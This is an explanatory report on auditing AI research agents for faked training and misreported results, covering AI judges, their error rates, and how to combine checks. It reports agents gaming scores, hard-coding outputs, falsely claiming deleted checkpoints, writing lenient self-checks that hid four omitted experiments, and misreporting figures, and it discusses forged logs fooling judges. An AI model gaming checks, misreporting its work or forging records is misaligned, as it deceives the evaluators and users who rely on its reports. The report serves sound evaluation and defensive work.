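Many ordinary requests are vaguer than any of these. A user who asks for "a model that predicts late payments" may want a trained one, but people also call hand-written formulas models. An agent that submits such a formula and says so has not broken a stated rule, though asking first would be better.

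Category rules need the most careful wording for programs that combine a trained network with hand-written code. According to the contest website, the NetHack Challenge's neural category was for agents "making substantial use" of a neural network. In the entry RAPH, a network handled the fighting and hand-written rules decided everything else. Fighting earned most of the points, so RAPH could reasonably qualify. Organisers who also want the network to make the larger decisions should list the parts that entrants may write by hand.

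## How often reviewers and AI judges are wrong, and how to combine checks

Checking whether an agent followed its instructions usually means reading what it did, and a ten-hour run can leave thousands of lines of commands and output. Few evaluators have time for that, so benchmarks give much of the reading to AI judges. PostTrainBench uses one to flag contamination, and DeltaML-Bench's audit relies partly on one, although its team never measured how often the audit is wrong. When a judge is wrong, either an honest agent loses its score or a fake model passes.

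### What a transcript audit involves

The judge receives the task's rules, the transcript and usually the files the agent left behind. MLE-bench, a 2024 benchmark based on Kaggle data-science contests, already inspected transcripts for cheating. *ResearchGym* uses an "inspection agent" that reads the logs, the history of saved versions and the changes to files after each run. It looks for signs of cheating, such as edits to the scoring code or suspiciously perfect results.

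Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate audit in *Into the Unknown*. They asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, mostly the papers' own authors, had proposed the directions. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, read each new paper along with its code, logs and result files, then answered a list of specific questions, about 18 of them on integrity. For each question, it recorded a pass, a fail or "undetermined", explained the answer and cited the evidence.

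A similar audit of a training claim might ask these questions:

1. Which command started the training, and did it finish?
2. Which weights did the program load at the start?
3. Which data files did it read?
4. Did the program that made the final predictions load the checkpoint from this run?
5. Where does each reported number first appear?

The judge should support each answer by citing a line of the transcript or a place in a file. A person can then check an accusation in a minute or two, and will notice if the cited line doesn't exist.

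A judge that only reads the transcript can't confirm what a file contains. The transcript may show "checkpoint saved", but a program can print those words without saving anything. The agent may also have replaced the file after the last command that displayed it. Somebody has to open the delivered file with code the agent didn't write.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work for this reason. One agent loads the submitted checkpoint and runs it on hidden test data. Another reads the transcripts and checks anything suspicious against the files. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on the transcript to know how well the checkpoint performs.

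The agent's own checks also deserve little trust. In one of the runs that Lee and colleagues studied, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a completeness check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. A judge who accepted "41/41" as evidence would have missed the four omitted experiments. The researchers read 64 transcripts by hand and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

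### How well judges find known faults

The clearest measurements come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Luo and colleagues tested a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge of research projects whose faults they already knew. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The results don't show how well human reviewers would do.

| Fault | Caught, paper only | Wrongly flagged, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | Wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
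|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting the run with the best test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When the judge saw only the paper, it flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones. Seeing the logs and code helped a lot, especially in catching test data used in training, which is easier to spot in code than in a paper. But the judge still flagged 30% of the sound projects.

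The 78% may also be too optimistic for faked training. Some faults were rare, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For example, they edited a project's code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the logs to match. Those logs accurately recorded the fault, whereas an agent that fakes its training has a strong incentive to write logs that hide it.

Luo and colleagues found some of the original faults by experiment, which worked better than reading. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect model could score only about 80% or 70%. One of the two research systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. Its scores were impossibly high because it had used invented or incomplete datasets, not because it had looked at the test answers.

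In another experiment, they gave the same system five finished trials and asked it to choose the best. It never chose the trial with the worst training and validation results. When they swapped the test scores so that this trial had the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. The final paper would not have revealed that test scores were influencing the choice. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a conference that the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing to track down".

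ResearchGym also planted known tricks during development and used them to refine the inspector's instructions. This is a sensible way to build an inspector, but catching those tricks is little evidence that it will catch tricks nobody thought to plant.

### What it means when a judge finds nothing

Zhong and colleagues began with a pilot in which agents tried to improve scientific models using the original researchers' code and data. The agents gamed the score in 5 of 12 tasks. Some wrote final outputs directly into the code or copied predictions from earlier runs, and some claimed that good checkpoints had been deleted by accident.

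The researchers then repaired the data splits, moved the test data out of the agents' reach and separated scoring from auditing. In the full study, four agents worked on 20 benchmarks, and the auditor flagged no runs. Three other agents re-audited half of the runs and agreed with every verdict. Auditors from all three model families also flagged every known case of cheating from the pilot.

Catching every known case is limited evidence that the checks work, because the known cases exclude any forgery that fooled everyone in the pilot. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their audits could miss subtler behaviour.

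The number of runs also limits the conclusion. Four agents on 20 benchmarks make 80 runs. If the auditor catches 80% of cheats, finding none in 80 runs is compatible with a true cheating rate of almost 5%. If it catches only 20%, the true rate could be as high as 18%.

One of the 20 benchmarks was TIDMAD, the dark-matter dataset on which Ma and colleagues' reviewers labelled 86% of the models as gaming. Zhong and colleagues tested different agents, which never saw a test score during their work, so these agents may have behaved better. But the audits also used different criteria. Ma and colleagues wrote their rubric for this problem and included waves drawn with a fixed height. Zhong and colleagues' auditors looked for four general types of gaming and for any other misconduct. A judge with no explanation of why a fixed height matters could easily mistake it for ordinary signal processing.

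### The 114 papers that failed

Lee and colleagues, many of them also at Carnegie Mellon, report a far higher failure rate. Their judge failed 114 of 135 papers on integrity, although the agents had received the rules in advance. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. (One paper could have several faults.)

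Only two of the 114 papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones, so 114 is not a count of fake models. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-examined the judge's decisions, gives more typical examples, such as an agent that did train a model but claimed 400 epochs in its paper when the logs show 320.

The pass mark was also strict, since a paper failed if the judge found fault on a single integrity question. Suppose a judge wrongly fails an honest answer 1% of the time and the errors are independent. With 18 questions, the chance that a flawless paper fails is

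1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 0.17.

If the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the chance is 60%. Lee and colleagues reduced random errors by having the judge grade each paper four times and counting a pass on a question only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. They also report that 104 papers still fail when a paper needs to satisfy only 90% of the questions, so the strict pass mark explains only a small part of the result.

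It is harder to say whether the judge was right. Lee and colleagues compared its grades with criticisms from the scientists who had set the tasks. Excluding comments that the rubric didn't cover, the judge agreed with all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, about 80% of those on major weaknesses and 69% of those on scientific quality. But Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to check the papers against the logs, so the comparison doesn't test the judge's integrity verdicts.

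In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also graded 30 of the papers with the same questions. The original judge had passed 6 of them on integrity, and Claude passed 12. Claude passed 7 papers that the original judge had failed, and failed 1 that the original judge had passed. Nobody settled these disagreements, so the true number could be closer to 6 or to 12.

GPT-6 Astra may have favoured its own papers, because it was also one of the nine agents being judged. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers, more than it passed for any other agent. But Claude also rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, and they also came first when a simple program matched the numbers in each paper to entries in the result files. The program could trace 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of each other agent. It checked only four of GPT-6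 Astra's papers, but the agreement makes it unlikely that favouritism explains the whole ranking.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. For *Beyond fabrication*, people checked whether the agents' files supported the numbers in the papers. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier answers, five labels changed.

### How much to believe a flag

Suppose 10% of runs are fake, and a judge catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 are fake and 900 are honest.

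- The judge flags 80 of the fakes.
- It also flags 45 honest runs, because 5% of 900 is 45.
- A flagged run is therefore fake with probability 80 / (80 + 45) = 0.64.
- The other 875 runs include the 20 fakes it missed, so an unflagged run is fake with probability 20 / 875, or about 0.02.

More than a third of the judge's accusations are false, even though it correctly clears 95% of honest runs. Honest runs far outnumber dishonest ones, so even a 5% error rate on them produces many false accusations.

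The result depends heavily on how common fakes are and how good the judge is. The last two rows of the table use the overall rates that Luo and colleagues measured for other research faults, so they are only a rough guide to fake training.

| Share of runs that are fake | Fakes caught | Honest runs flagged | Chance that a flagged run is fake | Chance that an unflagged run is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
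| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 78% | 30% | 22% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 44% | 11% | 10% |

In the last row, the judge has only the paper, and the evaluator learns almost nothing from a flag. The second row describes a benchmark where cheating is difficult. Most of its flags will be false alarms, so as a team gets better at preventing cheating, it should become more careful about accusing anyone.

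A further test can greatly strengthen a flag. Suppose 80% of fakes and only 4% of honest runs fail another test, such as resetting the weights, so a fake is 20 times as likely to fail it. The odds that a flagged run is fake are 80 to 45, or 1.78 to 1, a probability of 0.64. If the run also fails the new test, the odds rise to 1.78 × 20 = 35.6 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If it passes, the probability falls to 0.27.

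This calculation works only if the new test is independent of the judge. That means fakes that fool the judge must be no more likely than other fakes to pass the test, and a similar condition must hold for honest runs.

### Why a second judge may add little

Two judges who read the same forged log are not independent. Suppose 20 of the 100 fakes come with logs that would convince any reader. Two judges who each miss only those 20 will together still miss 20% of the fakes, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

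False alarms can coincide in the same way. Both judges may flag an honest agent's run because the agent deleted its training log. In the extreme case, they flag the same 125 runs, and the probability that a flagged run is fake stays at 0.64. An evaluator who counted the second flag as new evidence would put that probability at 0.97.

Asking the same judge again helps even less, because repetition mostly removes random errors, and a judge can make the same mistake every time. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%.

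Adding a different kind of check is more useful than adding another reader. *Beyond fabrication* tested its matching program and a language model on 129 numbers that people had labelled. Of the 35 numbers without proper support, the program wrongly accepted 6 and the language model 11, but only one was accepted by both. If their errors had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about two. The sample is small, but it suggests that the two methods rarely failed on the same numbers, even though the language model saw only evidence that the program had selected.

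The fault that the two methods were meant to detect is easy to miss. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the full sample, 47 did appear somewhere in the agent's files, but the agent had reported them as something else. One agent reported a standard deviation as the model's error, and others reported the result of a single run as an average over several. A judge who searches the files for the reported number will find it and may accept it, so the judge has to check which run produced it.

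The best second check on a training claim is usually one that doesn't use the agent's records, such as a weight reset or a rerun.

### Which checks to run first

An evaluator can save a lot of work by starting with the checks that take the least effort and stopping as soon as one settles the question. The effort estimates in the table are rough and assume a model that takes a few hours to train.

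| Check | Cost | What it can rule out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the weights with the base model and known models | Minutes | An untouched base model or a plain copy | A copy of a private model |
| Score the model on hidden data | Minutes | An invented score or a useless model | A borrowed model or a good heuristic |
| Reset the weights and score again | Minutes | A program that ignores its weights | A borrowed model |
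| Have an AI judge read the transcript, code and logs | About half an hour | Cheating that the agent left in plain sight | A careful forgery |
| Rerun the training on a clean machine | Hours | An invented log, or weights that the script can't produce | Rules or copied weights inside the script |
| Rerun it with shuffled labels | Hours, often several times over | A script that ignores the labels | Training data that include test answers |
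| Ask an expert to review disputed cases | Hours of the expert's time | Many of the false alarms from the other checks | Tricks the expert doesn't recognise |

The half-hour figure comes from Lee and colleagues, whose judging took about 28 minutes per paper, while an agent took more than 14 hours to produce one.

How far down the list to go depends on whether the user asked only for good results or for a trained model.

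If each rerun takes three hours, rerunning all 1,000 runs in the earlier example would take 3,000 hours, while rerunning only the 125 flagged ones would take 375. If the rerun has the same error rates as the test described above, it will catch 64 of the 80 flagged fakes and wrongly fail about two of the 45 flagged honest runs, so nearly all the remaining accusations are correct. But 36 of the 100 fakes escape, 20 because the judge never flagged them and 16 because they passed the rerun.

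Requiring two checks to agree before calling a model fake protects honest agents but lets more fakes through. That trade-off is reasonable before a public accusation. A company putting a model into a medical device might prefer to reject any model that fails either check, even though it will lose some good ones.

The evaluator should also rerun a random sample of the unflagged runs, because otherwise nobody will know how many fakes the judge misses. A sample of 50 out of 875 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 20 missed fakes. Rerunning the sample would take another 150 hours.

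### When the accused is honest

The strongest agents in PostTrainBench each had 84 runs. If all 84 were honest, a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about four of them, and the chance of at least one flag would be 99%. A count of flags is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also publishes the judge's error rate.

Until someone confirms a flag, the evaluator should mark the score as provisional instead of setting it to zero. The developer should see the evidence the judge cited and have a chance to supply missing records. Someone who didn't make the original decision should then review the case, since a second look cleared some of the models in Ma and colleagues' experiment. If the dispute continues, the evaluator can rerun the training at its own expense.

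"We could not confirm this" is a much weaker verdict than "this is false". The matching program in *Beyond fabrication* was cautious and left most numbers unconfirmed. In two samples of these unconfirmed numbers, people found proper support for 57% and 72%, so treating them as invented would have been wrong more often than right.

News reports can turn a careful finding into a broader accusation. Luo and colleagues found serious faults in both research systems, but no evidence that either had deliberately chosen a flattering metric or looked at the test data. NDTV nevertheless ran a headline saying that AI agents "might not be honest". The article included replies from developers of both systems. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, called the findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such systems come with warnings that they need human oversight.

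If the review clears a run, the evaluator should restore its score and correct any published ranking. The evaluator should also add the case to the examples used to test the judge. This is especially important if a developer uses the judge's verdicts to train new agents, because training would then penalise honest work that the judge wrongly flagged and reward forgeries that it missed.
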